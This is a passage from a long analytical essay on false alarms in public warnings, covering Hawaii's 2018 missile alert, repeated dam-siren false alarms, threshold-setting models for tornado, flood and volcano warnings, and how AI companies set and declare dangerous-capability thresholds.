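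Oliveira found that the officer had confused drills with real events at least twice before and that his colleagues had been uneasy about working with him. The state dismissed him. But Oliveira also found that the agency had replaced its alert software only a month before the false alert, with basic training that many staff thought inadequate, and that shifts were running their own drills outside the formal exercise programme. The FCC concluded in its final report, *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency January 13, 2018 False Alert* (2018), that neither the alert nor the delay in correcting it would have happened if Hawaii had put reasonable safeguards in place.

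The false alert went out because nobody checked the officer's belief against what his colleagues or the military knew before he acted on it. Pacific Command knew throughout that nobody had launched a missile. No sensor misfired, and no threshold was too low. Base rates also help to explain the error. Real attack calls are so rare that practically every call to the warning centre is a drill, and staff could mistake any drill for an attack. If they did so once in 1,000 drills and held 100 drills a year, they would send a false alert about once a decade, which is probably far more often than a real missile will come. Wiley criticised Hawaii for running an unusual number of unannounced drills, where other agencies normally schedule theirs. Unannounced drills are more realistic, which also makes them easier to mistake for an attack.

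### Thirty-eight minutes

Staff in the warning centre knew of the mistake within about a minute, when the officer's own phone sounded. The times here are Wiley's, and Oliveira's differ by a few minutes in places.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:07 | The alert goes out. |
| 8:09 | The agency's director tells the governor that it is false. |
| 8:10 | The agency and Pacific Command confirm that there is no launch. |
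| 8:12 | Staff cancel further transmission of the alert. |
| 8:20 | The agency posts on Facebook and Twitter that there is no threat. |
| 8:24 | The governor repeats this on Twitter. He had not known his password. |
| 8:27 | Staff meet to discuss how to send a correction. |
| 8:30 | They reach the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) on the second attempt, and agree on a message type within 45 seconds. |
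| 8:31 | A manager logs in to write the correction. |
| 8:45 | The correction reaches phones, televisions and radios. |

The cancellation at 8:12 stopped the alert from reaching phones that had been switched off or out of range, but it did not send an all-clear to people who already had the message. According to Oliveira, the officer who had sent the alert sat without responding when told to cancel it, until a colleague took over his mouse.

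None of the checklist's 20 steps dealt with a false alert. Hawaii Department of Defense (2018) called this the main cause of the delay, since staff had to set up a new type of message amid the confusion. Staff also wrongly believed that they needed to consult FEMA first. The agency's planners had already seen the need for an all-clear message, and Oliveira concluded that writing one in the two months before the alert would have prevented the delay.

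Communication problems made things worse. Calls from the public overwhelmed the agency's few staff, and some officials could not reach one another because mobile networks were overloaded. Agency staff had access to services that give emergency workers priority on the phone network, but none reported using them, according to NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert* (2018).

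A real missile would have taken 12 to 15 minutes to arrive, so the first official denial came at about the moment when people expected the explosion. It reached only those who were following the agency online or heard from someone who was. By 8:45 many others must have guessed the truth because nothing had happened. The correction was well worded, stating that there was "no missile threat or danger", which is the plain statement about safety that people in Ridgecrest wanted after their false earthquake alert.

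### What people did

Two studies seem to give different results on whether people took shelter. In *The Hawaii nuclear alert*, Gissing and Avci (2018) collected journalists' interviews with 207 people who received the warning. They counted 136, about two-thirds, as having taken protective action and 16 as having done nothing. In *Death was not in the agenda for the day*, DeYoung, Sutton and colleagues (2019) surveyed volunteers recruited through social media and email. Most did not shelter at once and instead looked for more information, according to the University of Georgia's *Don't panic*.

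Much of the difference comes from what each study counts as protection. Gissing and Avci's 136 include people who phoned others to warn them or to say how they felt. Only 43 said they had tried to shelter in the building where they were, 15 had set out to shelter elsewhere and 12 had left an open space to find cover. Some people may have been counted twice, so that is at most 70 people, or about a third of respondents, which is compatible with DeYoung's result.

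Both samples are skewed, probably in opposite directions. Journalists look for vivid stories, so they probably quoted a disproportionate number of people who ran for cover. A survey that recruits through social media will over-represent people who checked social media. Neither sample can show what share of Hawaii's residents sheltered.

People normally check before acting in emergencies, which disaster researchers call milling. Gissing and Avci's interviewees checked social media (26 people), checked websites (16) and listened for sirens (16). A few decided that the alert was false because they heard no siren. Another 64 may not have checked at all. In an interview with Harlow for *Study Highlights Residents Reactions to False Missile Alert*, DeYoung called the response "delayed, but calm" and objected to headlines about panic. The delay was harmless that day, but if a real missile had been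 12 minutes away, it could have used up most of the time people had.

Milling also spread the correction. Tulsi Gabbard, then a Hawaii congresswoman, quickly tweeted that the alert was a mistake, and 16% of DeYoung's respondents said they had seen and shared her message. Among Gissing and Avci's interviewees who mentioned how they learned the alert was false, 21 found out from social media and 12 from the official text.

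*Social Media Reactions to an Errant Warning of a Ballistic Missile Threat* (Murthy, Krishna and colleagues, 2019) analysed 14,530 tweets, the number left after removing retweets and quotations from an initial 127,125. Of these, 5,880 were posted before the correction and 8,650 after it. Before the correction, people tried to make sense of the alert, passed it on, asked whether it was genuine and expressed fear. Afterwards, many tweets denounced public officials, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Lesson from last year's false missile alert in Hawaii* (2019). The researchers found tweets by searching for words such as "missile and Hawaii", so some of the anger probably came from people who were not in Hawaii.

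Researchers at the University of California, Irvine, analyzed more than a million tweets from people likely to live in Hawaii. Many stayed anxious for days after the all-clear, according to UC Irvine's *Tweets show lingering fear after Hawaii's false missile alert*. Those who had been the most anxious before the alert became less anxious after it. Roxane Cohen Silver, one of the researchers, suggested to Medical Xpress (2019) that the threat of death had put their everyday worries into perspective. These findings are about distress, and people who stayed anxious for days could still believe the next warning.

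### Did people stop believing alerts?

Hawaii has not had another missile alert to show whether people would now ignore one, so the evidence consists of what people say. In DeYoung's survey, some respondents said they no longer trusted their local government to handle an emergency. A majority said they would be more likely to trust a future tsunami warning than a future missile warning. The false alarm may therefore have mostly damaged trust in missile warnings. But nobody had asked these people to compare the two before January 2018, and they may always have found tsunami warnings easier to believe, because tsunamis have struck Hawaii and missiles have not.

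There is some evidence that the loss of trust spread to other hazards. Hawaii Emergency Management Agency's *Hurricane Behavioral Survey* (2018), prompted partly by the alert, collected answers from 2,488 households 11 months after it. The consultants who ran the survey found that residents' confidence in emergency managers had been strong in a similar survey in 2010 but had since dropped. They wrote of "the trust that was lost in 2018" and advised the state to plan for 19% of residents to use public hurricane shelters, compared with 37% in 2010.

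The fall from 37% to 19% exaggerates the loss of trust. The lower figure counts only households that were "very likely" to evacuate if told to (48%) and whose first choice was a public shelter (39%). Residents also found public shelters less attractive than in 2010, which has no obvious connection to the missile alert. The figures for evacuation alone are closer, with 58% saying in 2010 that they would leave, compared with the later 48%. Even that gap may be partly due to wording, since many people who are only fairly likely to evacuate would presumably go.

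The survey also cannot separate the effect of the false alert from the effects of other events over those nine years, including an unusual number of disasters and near-disasters in 2018. Hawaii's alert went to the whole state, so there was no comparison group, as there was for Israel's false earthquake alert. The survey is fair evidence that trust in the state's emergency managers was lower after the alert, but it does little to show how much of the fall the alert caused.

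Other residents said the alert had made them prepare. *Level of Emergency Preparedness Before and After a False Missile Alert* (Qureshi, Glauberman and colleagues, 2019) reports a 50-question survey of 209 adults on Oahu in the weeks afterwards. Those whom the alert had made more anxious were more likely to have made and practised an emergency plan since then, and to have urged friends to prepare. The study used a convenience sample, 71% of it women, and relied on people's memory of how prepared they had been before the alert.

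People who lose trust in official warnings can also prepare more. Someone who doubts that the state will warn them properly has a reason to store water and agree on a meeting place, just as players in the online forecasting game bought more protection once they stopped trusting forecasts of a safe season. The same person might be slower to act on the next official message, but Qureshi's survey measured preparation, so it provides little evidence about this.

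DeYoung was reassuring, and cited broader disaster research which finds that false alarms generally do not make people disregard later alerts. The tornado studies are more divided, but they deal with repeated false alarms, and Hawaii had only one, with a public explanation within three weeks.

### Eight false alarms from one siren

The dam siren above Carnation, Washington, is a better case for studying repetition. After its first false alarm, in July 2020, a city official said he was pleased that most people had taken it seriously (Fox News, 2020). After the eighth, in March 2024, resident Morgan Henley told FOX 13 Seattle that his first thought was "this isn’t real" (*Carnation evacuated by another false alarm from Tolt River Dam*).

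According to the same FOX 13 report, the eighth alarm prompted an immediate evacuation of the whole town, which is hard to reconcile with the mayor's account of finding nobody else at the evacuation site. Nobody seems to have counted who left after any of the eight alarms. The change from 2020 to 2024 fits a cry-wolf effect, but the only evidence for it is a few people's impressions.

Carnation residents had more reason for doubt than people in Hawaii did, because almost none of their false alarms had been explained. City leaders said they knew the cause of only one, an accidental button press, according to KING 5's *Carnation leaders plan to sue Seattle Public Utilities after latest false alarm*. People can judge the next alarm afresh if a known fault has been repaired, but after seven unexplained false alarms they can reasonably expect the next to be false too.

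Staying at home may still be a mistake. If the siren gives two false alarms a year and the dam would fail once in 1,000 years, about one alarm in 2,000 is real. Most people would walk uphill for an hour to avoid a one in 2,000 chance of drowning, although they might do it less willingly after repeated false alarms.

The day after the eighth false alarm at the Tolt Dam, Carnation's mayor, Jim Ribail, announced steps to hold the dam's operator, Seattle Public Utilities, to account, according to Valley Record's *Carnation pursues legal action after another false alarm at Tolt Dam* (2024). The city wanted the system shut down and emergency staff posted at the dam until a phone-based system was ready. The operator later reconnected the siren at the city's request, and City of Carnation's *Be Dam Ready* (2025) invited residents to a full test and evacuation drill on 1 November 2025. The operator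 now plans one audible test a year. In 2020 it sounded the sirens every Wednesday at noon, so residents heard far more tests than false alarms. Fewer tests might reduce warning fatigue, and practising the evacuation walk once a year seems more useful than hearing a siren weekly and staying put.

### Los Angeles, January 2025

An alert can also be right about the danger but reach the wrong people. On 9 January 2025, while wildfires burned in several parts of Los Angeles County, officials meant to send an evacuation warning to people near the Kenneth Fire, on the county's western edge. It went to phones across the county, which has nearly ten million residents. A correction followed about 20 minutes later, but some phones were still getting stray alerts the next day.

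In a review published that May, Robert Garcia, a member of Congress whose district is in the county, traced the error to missing area data. Staff had marked the correct area on the map, but the data never reached the federal alert system, probably because of a network fault, and the software did not warn them. Without a boundary, the message went to everyone. It also named no place, so recipients could not tell from the text that it was meant for somebody else.

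A second officer would probably not have caught this, since the alert looked correct on the sender's screen. The remedy is software that blocks any local alert without a boundary. It would be hard to learn much about trust from the episode, because many people were receiving genuine evacuation orders that week and could see smoke. The warning may have felt to them more like a close call than a false alarm.

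### Do the new safeguards work?

Within weeks, Hawaii's agency required two qualified officers to approve every test and real alert, prepared a correction message in advance, told supervisors to oversee drills and asked its software supplier to separate tests from live alerts more clearly. It also suspended missile drills. The FCC recommended similar measures to every state in April 2018. It also advised agencies to correct a false alert over the same systems that carried it and to avoid phrases such as "This is Not a Drill" in tests.

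In 2018 the FCC then ordered broadcasters and other companies that relay alerts to tell it within 24 hours of learning that they have sent a false one, and to use equipment that rejects messages with invalid digital signatures (NPSTC, *FCC Seeks to Improve Reliability of Emergency Alerts*, 2018). Neither rule would have changed much in Hawaii, because an authorised officer sent that alert through the proper channel, and a report the next day would not have shortened the 38-minute delay in correcting it. The reports may help the FCC find recurring faults.

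The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, of which FEMA is part, urged FEMA to require software features such as the ability to preview and cancel an alert, and to make suppliers train the agencies that use their products. Alerts can fail without these measures. In June 2017, for example, officials in Florida tried to send a missing-child alert to 54 counties without knowing that the software could reach only 31, so 23 counties never got it (Civil Beat, 2018). FEMA agreed to improve its dealings with suppliers. More than six years later, the software again gave no warning before letting the Los Angeles error through.

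There is a good argument for Hawaii's two-person rule but almost no data on it. The rule would have worked on 13 January, because the other officers had understood the recording, but it would fail if two people misheard the same message. Calling Pacific Command back would be a stronger check, since the answer would not depend on what anyone in the room had heard. The agency reached the command within three minutes of the alert, and a missile takes 12 to 15 minutes to arrive, which leaves time to spend a minute on this check.

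A record without false alerts since 2018 would also be weak evidence that the new procedure works. The agency had 26 clean drills before the one that went wrong, and a run that long would happen about one time in 20 even if each drill had an 11% chance of ending in a false alert. Missile drills stopped after January 2018, which removed the occasion for the error without testing the new procedure. The prepared correction is easier to assess, because the agency can time it in an exercise that never reaches the public. In 2018, staff needed 14 minutes from logging in to sending the correction. Gissing and Avci report that the new cancellation command takes seconds to activate.

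## Where should the threshold be set when false alarms cost credibility?

Hawaii could have prevented its false alert without sending any fewer real ones. When errors come from uncertain evidence, as they do for tornadoes, someone has to choose a threshold, and the cost-loss rule finds the best one only if people respond equally often at every setting. To drop that assumption, let r be the share of people who respond, which may depend on how accurate past alerts have been. The value of a threshold is then:

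value = r × [hits × (L − C) − false alarms × C]

C is the cost of responding and L is the loss that responding prevents. People who ignore an alert neither incur C nor prevent L, so r multiplies the whole bracket.

Suppose L is 100, C is 1, and ten events occur. The middle and strict settings below have the same hits and false alarms as in the tornado example, but the response rates are invented.

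| Setting | Hits | False alarms | False alarm ratio | Value if everyone responds | Response rate | Value at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 9 | 51 | 85% | 840 | 50% | 420 |
| Middle | 7 | 21 | 75% | 672 | 70% | 470 |
| Strict | 5 | 5 | 50% | 490 | 80% | 392 |

If everyone responded, the sensitive setting would be best by a wide margin, despite its 51 false alarms. At the response rates in the table, the middle setting is best. The two are equal when the sensitive setting's response rate is 80% (672 ÷ 840) of the middle setting's. For example, if 70% of people respond at the middle setting, the sensitive setting is better only if more than 56% respond to it.

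The 80% figure depends partly on the detector. The tornado service's lenient threshold caught nine tornadoes with 101 false alarms. If the sensitive setting produced that many false alarms, it would be worth 790 at full response and would need at least 85% of the middle setting's response rate. The figure also depends on C, the cost of responding. If C were 10, the sensitive setting would be worth 300 at full response, compared with 420 for the middle setting and 400 for the third, so it would come last even if nobody lost faith in it. Credibility therefore matters most to the choice of threshold when C is low, because false alarms then do little harm except through their effect on later responses.

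For setting the threshold, only the relative fall in response caused by false alarms matters. People also ignore warnings for other reasons, but a reason that halves response at every threshold doesn't change which threshold is best. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, notes that 40% of residents under mandatory evacuation orders stayed put as Hurricane Ike approached the Gulf Coast in 2008, although officials had warned of "certain death". One explanation, from research on how people choose between losses, is that they tend to gamble, in this case by staying, rather than accept a certain loss by evacuating. This tendency would reduce response even to a service that had never raised a false alarm.

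### Roulston and Smith's model

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, worked out the best threshold for weather warnings when users are intolerant of false alarms. They begin with Aesop's shepherd boy. If six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10 by running to help, and a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each, responding costs $60 and could prevent a $600 loss. The boy should therefore have cried wolf whenever he thought the chance of one was above 10%, even though up to 90% of his cries could then have been false. The villagers gave up on him at a false alarm rate of about 67%. Roulston and Smith suggest that his mistake may have been to overestimate how rational the villagers were.

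In their model, a forecaster knows the probability of the event each day and warns when it exceeds a threshold. The share of people who comply is the threshold raised to the power λ, which measures the strength of the cry-wolf effect. If λ is 0, everyone complies at any threshold. If λ is 0.2, about 79% comply when the threshold is 30%, but only about 40% when it is 1%. If λ is 1, those figures fall to 30% and 1%.

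In the simplest case, λ is 1, the cost of responding is negligible, and forecasts are equally likely to take any value from 0% to 100%. A forecaster who uses a threshold t warns before a share 1 − t² of all events, and a share t of people comply. The loss prevented is proportional to t × (1 − t²), which is greatest when t is 1 ÷ √3, or about 58%. Without the cry-wolf effect, the best threshold would be close to zero. The UK Met Office used a threshold of 60% for its early warnings of severe weather. That looks much too high under the ordinary cost-loss rule, but Roulston and Smith suggest that imperfect compliance might justify it.

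They then varied λ and how common confident forecasts were, since such forecasts are rare for extreme weather. When responding cost 1% of the loss, the largest saving came with λ near 0.2 and confident forecasts fairly common. A threshold of about 30% then cut average costs to less than half of what they would have been at the 1% threshold that the cost-loss rule recommends. When responding cost 10% of the loss, average costs fell by at most about 30%, and when it cost half the loss, there was little to gain.

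A high threshold helped little when users were very intolerant of false alarms. Such users respond only to near-certain forecasts, which are hardly ever issued for rare events, so a stricter threshold cut average costs by less than 5%. Roulston and Smith think the Met Office's 60% threshold probably implied users of this kind, with λ perhaps above 3. In their model, that threshold is justified only if the public is so sceptical that the choice of threshold makes little difference.

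The power formula is the weak point. It was chosen because it has the right general shape, and it was not fitted to any data. It implies that practically nobody responds when the threshold is near zero, however terrible the hazard. The paper acknowledges that forecasters know little about how compliance depends on the threshold, that people copy their neighbours, and that the best threshold would shift over time if compliance depended on recent false alarms.

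### Floods and volcanoes

Later researchers have modelled how trust rises and falls with each warning. Sawada, Kanai and Kotani (2022), in *Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness*, simulated 1,000 years of floods in an imaginary town with a levee. Each year the forecaster estimates the chance that the river will top the levee and warns if that chance exceeds a threshold. A warning reduces the damage by an amount that depends on the town's preparedness, which is half memory of past floods and half trust in the warnings. Memory fades with a half-life of 25 years. Trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, rises by 0.1 after a hit and falls by 0.1 after a miss or a false alarm.

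In one run, a series of false alarms over about ten years greatly reduced the town's trust. When a severe flood came 12 years later, the forecaster warned correctly, but the damage was greater than in an older version of the model, in which preparedness depended on memory alone. In the older version, a forecaster should warn at almost any chance of a flood if responding costs nothing. With trust included, the best threshold was fairly high even when responding was free, because each false alarm made later floods more damaging. Sawada and colleagues call this the "implicit cost" of a false alarm.

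Trust mattered more in towns with high levees, because floods there are too rare to keep memories fresh and the forecaster seldom gets a hit that could rebuild trust. It also mattered more when forecasts were accurate, because a forecaster with a poor detector has to choose a threshold that detects floods tolerably well, which leaves little room to adjust it for the public's sake. The best threshold rose when a false alarm reduced trust eight times as much as a miss. But misses also reduced trust, which the formula at the start of this section leaves out, so a high threshold may lose credibility too.

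These results depend on assumptions about trust that the researchers did not estimate from records of real towns, so they cannot show that the cry-wolf effect exists. The equal steps of 0.1 look too harsh for tornado warnings. With three false alarms for every hit, trust would lose 0.3 and gain 0.1 over four warnings, and would soon fall to zero and stay there. Yet Lim and colleagues found no lower response in counties where every recent warning had been false. Either a hit restores more trust than a false alarm removes, or people do not keep a running tally of hits and false alarms.

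Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Determining the threshold of issuing flash flood warnings*, simulated 500 residents of Liulin, a Chinese town where a flash flood in August 2021 left 21 people dead and four missing despite official warnings. Each simulated resident decides whether to leave by weighing the warnings against what the neighbours are doing. Accurate warnings increase the weight residents give to later ones, while misses and false alarms reduce it.

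In the model, casualties fell slowly as the weight people gave to warnings, rather than to their neighbours' behaviour, rose from 0 to 0.4. They then fell quickly, reaching zero at 0.6. When people rely mainly on their neighbours, everybody waits for somebody else to leave first. If real towns behave like this, false alarms may do almost no harm to a town with plenty of trust but a great deal to one just above the tipping point, and an average effect would describe neither. The best threshold was lower when forecasts were more accurate, and adjusting it to people's tolerance of errors helped only if the forecasts were good. The model counts only casualties, not the cost of needless evacuations, so it makes low thresholds look better than they are.

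Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026) tested a machine-learning system in *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*. The system uses four days of seismic readings to score the likelihood of an eruption in the next two days. They applied it to past records of five volcanoes that were not used to train it. At Whakaari, a New Zealand island where an eruption in 2019 killed 22 people, they assumed that a false alarm costs $0.5 million and that one missed eruption in five costs $20 million. At a score threshold of 0.6, the forecasts would have cut losses by 36% over the period studied. The best threshold, known only in hindsight, was 0.89. The score is not a true probability, so neither threshold can be compared directly with a cost-loss ratio.

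At Ontake, in Japan, where an eruption killed 63 people in 2014, the forecasts would have cut losses by about 90% despite 40 false alarms. That result is based on a single eruption. Ardid and colleagues conclude that agencies should generally prioritize avoiding misses over overall accuracy, provided they can keep the public's trust.

Their calculation assumes that people act on every alert (r = 1). If they acted on only half, the saving at Ontake would be about 45%, still well worth having. Lower response reduces the value of alerts but cannot make a worthwhile system harmful, as long as people ignore true and false alerts equally often. At a volcano, the response depends less on thousands of households than on a few officials and tour operators, who can close a trail or cancel a boat. False alarms cost the operators money while visitors get most of the protection, so operators may press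 for a stricter threshold than visitors would choose.

### How steeply does response fall?

The slope in all these models has to be measured, and the tornado studies offer several estimates. The table applies them to the three settings, assuming that 70% of people respond at the middle one. Jauernic and van den Broeke's figure comes from a survey of 640 students. According to Sawada and colleagues' summary, the odds of sheltering fell by nearly 1% for each extra point of perceived false alarm ratio. The last row applies the probability matching that Bliss and colleagues saw in the laboratory, so its response rates are 15%, 25% and 50%.

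| Estimate | Sensitive | Middle | Strict | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect (Lim and colleagues) | 588 | 470 | 343 | Sensitive |
| Jauernic and van den Broeke, sheltering | 570 | 470 | 367 | Sensitive |
| Trainor and colleagues, any action | 551 | 470 | 389 | Sensitive |
| Trainor and colleagues, sheltering | 494 | 470 | 435 | Sensitive, narrowly |
| Probability matching | 126 | 168 | 245 | Strict |

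The sensitive setting is best under every field estimate and worst under the laboratory estimate. Probability matching probably overstates how sharply false alarms reduce people's response to public warnings, because a family has more to lose than the students in the laboratory did and can often check a warning for itself.

The sheltering estimate is the main concern because the result depends on the assumption that 70% of households shelter at the middle setting. The same fall in the odds of sheltering causes a larger proportional drop when fewer people shelter to begin with. If only half of households sheltered at the middle setting, this estimate would make the three settings worth 319, 336 and 379, with the strict one best. A low starting rate is realistic, since only about a third of the people in Gissing and Avci's interviews said they had tried to shelter from the Hawaii missile. But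 the estimate comes from only 17 weather events, and its figure for the strict setting assumes that the slope holds down to a false alarm ratio of 50%, which few of the counties had. It also compares sheltering with doing nothing, and ignores people who did something in between.

The casualty study by Simmons and Sutter falls between these results. It found that trading detections against false alarms would leave casualties about the same. Overall, the field evidence favours a sensitive threshold where responding is easy and most people already do it. The case for a sensitive threshold is much less certain where few people respond, and a service would do better to find out why they don't before changing its threshold.

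Earthquake studies record attitudes, so they don't show how much response falls as false alarms increase. On the figures from Minson and colleagues, lowering the alert threshold from a 10% to a 5% chance of damage raises the loss saved from 71% to 80%. The change is worthwhile only if response stays above 89% of its earlier level, which leaves less room for decline than in the tornado example. But people would feel real shaking in most of the extra false alarms, so trust should suffer less.

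Agencies may also be able to reduce how much credibility they lose with each false alarm. Mackie (2023) advises in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations* that people who understand why a false alarm happened will usually respond as readily to the next warning, and that explanations afterwards can make them more willing to accept repeated false alarms. Explaining a false alarm takes few resources and, unlike raising the threshold, doesn't cause missed events. Ardid and colleagues note that people still evacuate for tsunami warnings, which are often false, and see this as a sign that credibility depends on communication and institutional trust as well as on the number of false alarms.

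### Stating the probability

Roulston and Smith advised forecasters to give probabilities instead of choosing a warning threshold for other people. A forecaster who only issues a warning is implicitly guessing how burdensome a response is for users and how many false alarms they will tolerate. Giving the probability leaves both judgements to the users. It could also help credibility, since a tornado that fails to arrive after a forecast of 20% does not prove the forecaster wrong.

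*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) compared stating the probability of freezing with reducing false alarms. According to the press release, carried by InsuranceNewsNet as *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015), 354 psychology students played the role of a company that salts a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000 a night, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000. Some students got advice on whether to salt, and the researchers varied how often that advice was a false alarm. Under the cost-loss rule, salting was worthwhile when the chance of freezing was above 20%.

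Students who got 38 false alarms in 56 recommendations (68%) trusted the advice less, followed it less and earned less than students who got 29 in 45 (64%). The researchers called this a significant but moderate cry-wolf effect. Lower trust may not explain all of the difference in earnings, because the 11 extra recommendations caught only two more freezing nights, and following all 11 would have cost $11,000 to avoid $10,000 in penalties.

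Lowering the false alarm rate slightly did not significantly change compliance or the quality of decisions, and both very low and very high rates led to worse decisions. Adding the probability of freezing improved compliance and decisions more than reducing false alarms did. If that holds outside the laboratory, a service with a credibility problem should publish its probabilities before it raises its threshold.

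Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, found that the benefit of showing people probabilities depends on which action the probabilities need to prompt. Their student volunteers played 100 rounds of a game in which they could pay a fixed cost for protection or risk losing 100 tokens. The chance of the loss changed every round and averaged 50%. Without further information, the best choice was to pay in the version where protection cost 25 tokens and to take the risk in the version where it cost 75. Before each round, some players saw the probability of a loss, some got a plain recommendation, some got both and some got neither.

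Recommendations were better at keeping players to the choice that was best on average, but probabilities were better at getting them to depart from it when the forecast called for that, as a public alert must. Recommendations alone were more vulnerable to the cry-wolf effect, which the researchers attributed to their false certainty. Players given both did nearly as well as the better group in each situation. Explaining how the recommendation was worked out did not help as much as giving the probability. A tornado warning that said "take shelter now" and gave the chance of a tornado would combine the two in the same way, although real tornadoes are far rarer than the losses in this game.

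Showing probabilities can also make people less likely to respond where the service wants them to. *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* compared the US National Weather Service's usual warning, a plain outline on a map, with five versions that showed the chance of a tornado. Three used numbers alone and two added colour. In both experiments, people understood the likelihood better and trusted the warning more with each of the five versions than with the outline.

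When the outline marked a 10% chance, people who saw probabilities made fewer correct shelter decisions where the chance was low and more where it was high. When it marked about 30%, they made better decisions overall. In interviews, people with experience of tornadoes said they would not shelter at a 10% chance but would look for information and pass it on. So if the service believes people should shelter at 10%, a plain outline gets more of them to do so than one with probabilities, but only by hiding how unlikely the tornado is.

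Colour caused several misunderstandings in the same experiments, and other studies of colour displays have had mixed results. *The Visual Language of Tornado Warnings* (Fields, 2025) cites some in which probability displays increased protective action, others in which the effect depended on how likely the tornado was, and one in which it varied with the design and colour scheme. Plain outlines are also misread, because people tend to assume that the danger is greatest at the centre, when it is greatest at the edge nearest the storm.

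Fields showed 347 people three simulated warnings each, either traditional or with probabilities. People found the probability version more novel and dramatic, and it took no significant extra mental effort. But those who saw the traditional version rated a tornado as more likely and more severe, and were more inclined to protect themselves. Some of that difference is appropriate, because an honest display should show people far from the storm that they are at less risk. Participants reported little warning fatigue, and those who reported more of it trusted forecasters more, which doesn't fit well with the idea that fatigue makes people stop believing warnings.

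### Graded alerts

Graded alerts are a compromise between a single threshold and a bare number. The service sets several thresholds and gives different advice at each. In the invented example, it could issue a top-level alert in the ten cases that pass the strict threshold, five of which are real. The next 18 cases include two real events, and the 32 after that include two more.

| Level | Alerts | Real events | Chance of being real | Value if everyone shelters | Share who shelter | Value at that share |
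|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 10 | 5 | 50% | 490 | 80% | 392 |
| Middle | 18 | 2 | 11% | 182 | 50% | 91 |
| Low | 32 | 2 | 6% | 168 | 30% | 50 |

With these invented response rates, the total is 533, better than the 470 from the best single setting. People respond most where the danger is most likely, and the weaker alerts still protect some people.

The gain shrinks if false alarms at the lower levels make people less likely to respond to the top level. If they reduced that response from 80% to about 67%, the graded system would do no better than the single middle setting. Such spillover does happen. Residents in the South, for example, counted tornado watches as false alarms. Fire-danger ratings seem to avoid the problem because they describe the day's conditions and do not imply that a fire is about to start. Ardid and colleagues recommend presenting volcanic alerts in the same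 way.

Each extra level also brings less benefit than the last. Merging the low and middle levels in the example would give 50 alerts with an 8% chance of being real. If 40% of people sheltered, those alerts would be worth 140, against 141 for the two levels kept apart. Few residents would act differently at 6% and at 11%, so the additional level would give them one more thing to remember and almost no extra protection. A sensible limit is one level for each action people can take. The three stages in the Liulin model follow that principle, with a rainstorm alert two hours ahead, a warning to get ready an hour ahead and an order to leave with 30 minutes to go. None of these studies compared systems with different numbers of levels, so how many it takes to confuse people is a matter of judgement.

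Alert levels can also change too often. The volcano forecasts update every ten minutes, so a score hovering around the threshold could switch an alert on and off all day. Ardid and colleagues kept each alert in force until the score had stayed below the threshold for five days. With this rule and a threshold of 0.7, Whakaari was under alert on 118 of 1,645 days (7%), including the days before the fatal eruption. The rule gives people fewer separate alerts to tire of and does not make the system miss more eruptions, but each closure lasts longer, and tour operators lose money on the extra days.

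## How can an alert about a dangerous AI capability be wrong?

An alert about a dangerous AI capability is a claim about what people could do with the model if nothing stopped them, so it is false if the model lacked the capability. Agencies that warn of tornadoes and volcanic eruptions can count their false alarms by checking whether the event happened, but companies that issue alerts about their own AI models mostly cannot. A lack of harm doesn't show that an alert was false, because the company follows the alert with safeguards meant to prevent misuse, and a model can have the capability for years without anybody misusing it.

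### From a threat scenario to a declaration

Google's work on hacking shows how a company turns a general worry into an alert. In its threat scenario, AI makes highly damaging cyberattacks much cheaper. According to the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Google studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous 15 years, including ransomware and data theft. For each attack, it asked one or two specialists what each of seven stages had cost, from scouting the target to doing the damage. It also estimated how much of each stage AI could foreseeably take over.

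Google turned the scenario into a threshold it calls a critical capability level. A model reaches the level for hacking if it helps enough with major attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Nobody can measure that harm directly, so Google gives the model hacking challenges designed for experienced professionals and uses the results to estimate how much an attacker would save.

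Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) sets an "alert threshold" below the critical level to flag that a model may reach that level before the next full assessment. When a model passes the alert threshold, Google has to assess how close it is to the critical level and prepare a response, usually more safeguards. If the model turns out to be far from the critical level, Google may respond by moving the alert threshold. Passing the threshold therefore triggers an internal check, whereas a weather service's threshold triggers the public warning itself. Google may still conclude after the check that the model is not dangerous.

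The gap between the alert threshold and the critical level is a safety margin. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), a summary of that model's tests, if a model is below the alert threshold, the company can assume that no model it develops before the next round of tests will reach the critical level. The margin therefore has to be at least as wide as the progress expected between rounds. For example, if the critical level is 80 points on some scale and models gain ten points between rounds, the alert threshold can be no higher than 70. If progress speeds up to 20 points a round, the threshold has to fall to 60, and more models well short of the critical level will pass it.

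The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for hacking, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends which safeguards are enough. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before its release. Anthropic tied its thresholds to "AI Safety Levels", and the third level, ASL-3, brings stronger protection against theft and misuse. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026.

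Declaring that a model has crossed a capability threshold is a matter of judgement. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from an industry body, concludes that no single test is likely to show that a model has crossed a biology threshold, and that nobody yet knows which combination of evidence would. Most thresholds require "significant" or "meaningful" help to an attacker, but AI companies have not agreed what those words mean, and they measure the help against different baselines.

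| Biology threshold | Who gets the help | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 |
| Anthropic, as of May 2025 | People with a basic science or engineering background, funding and up to a year | Online resources of 2023 |
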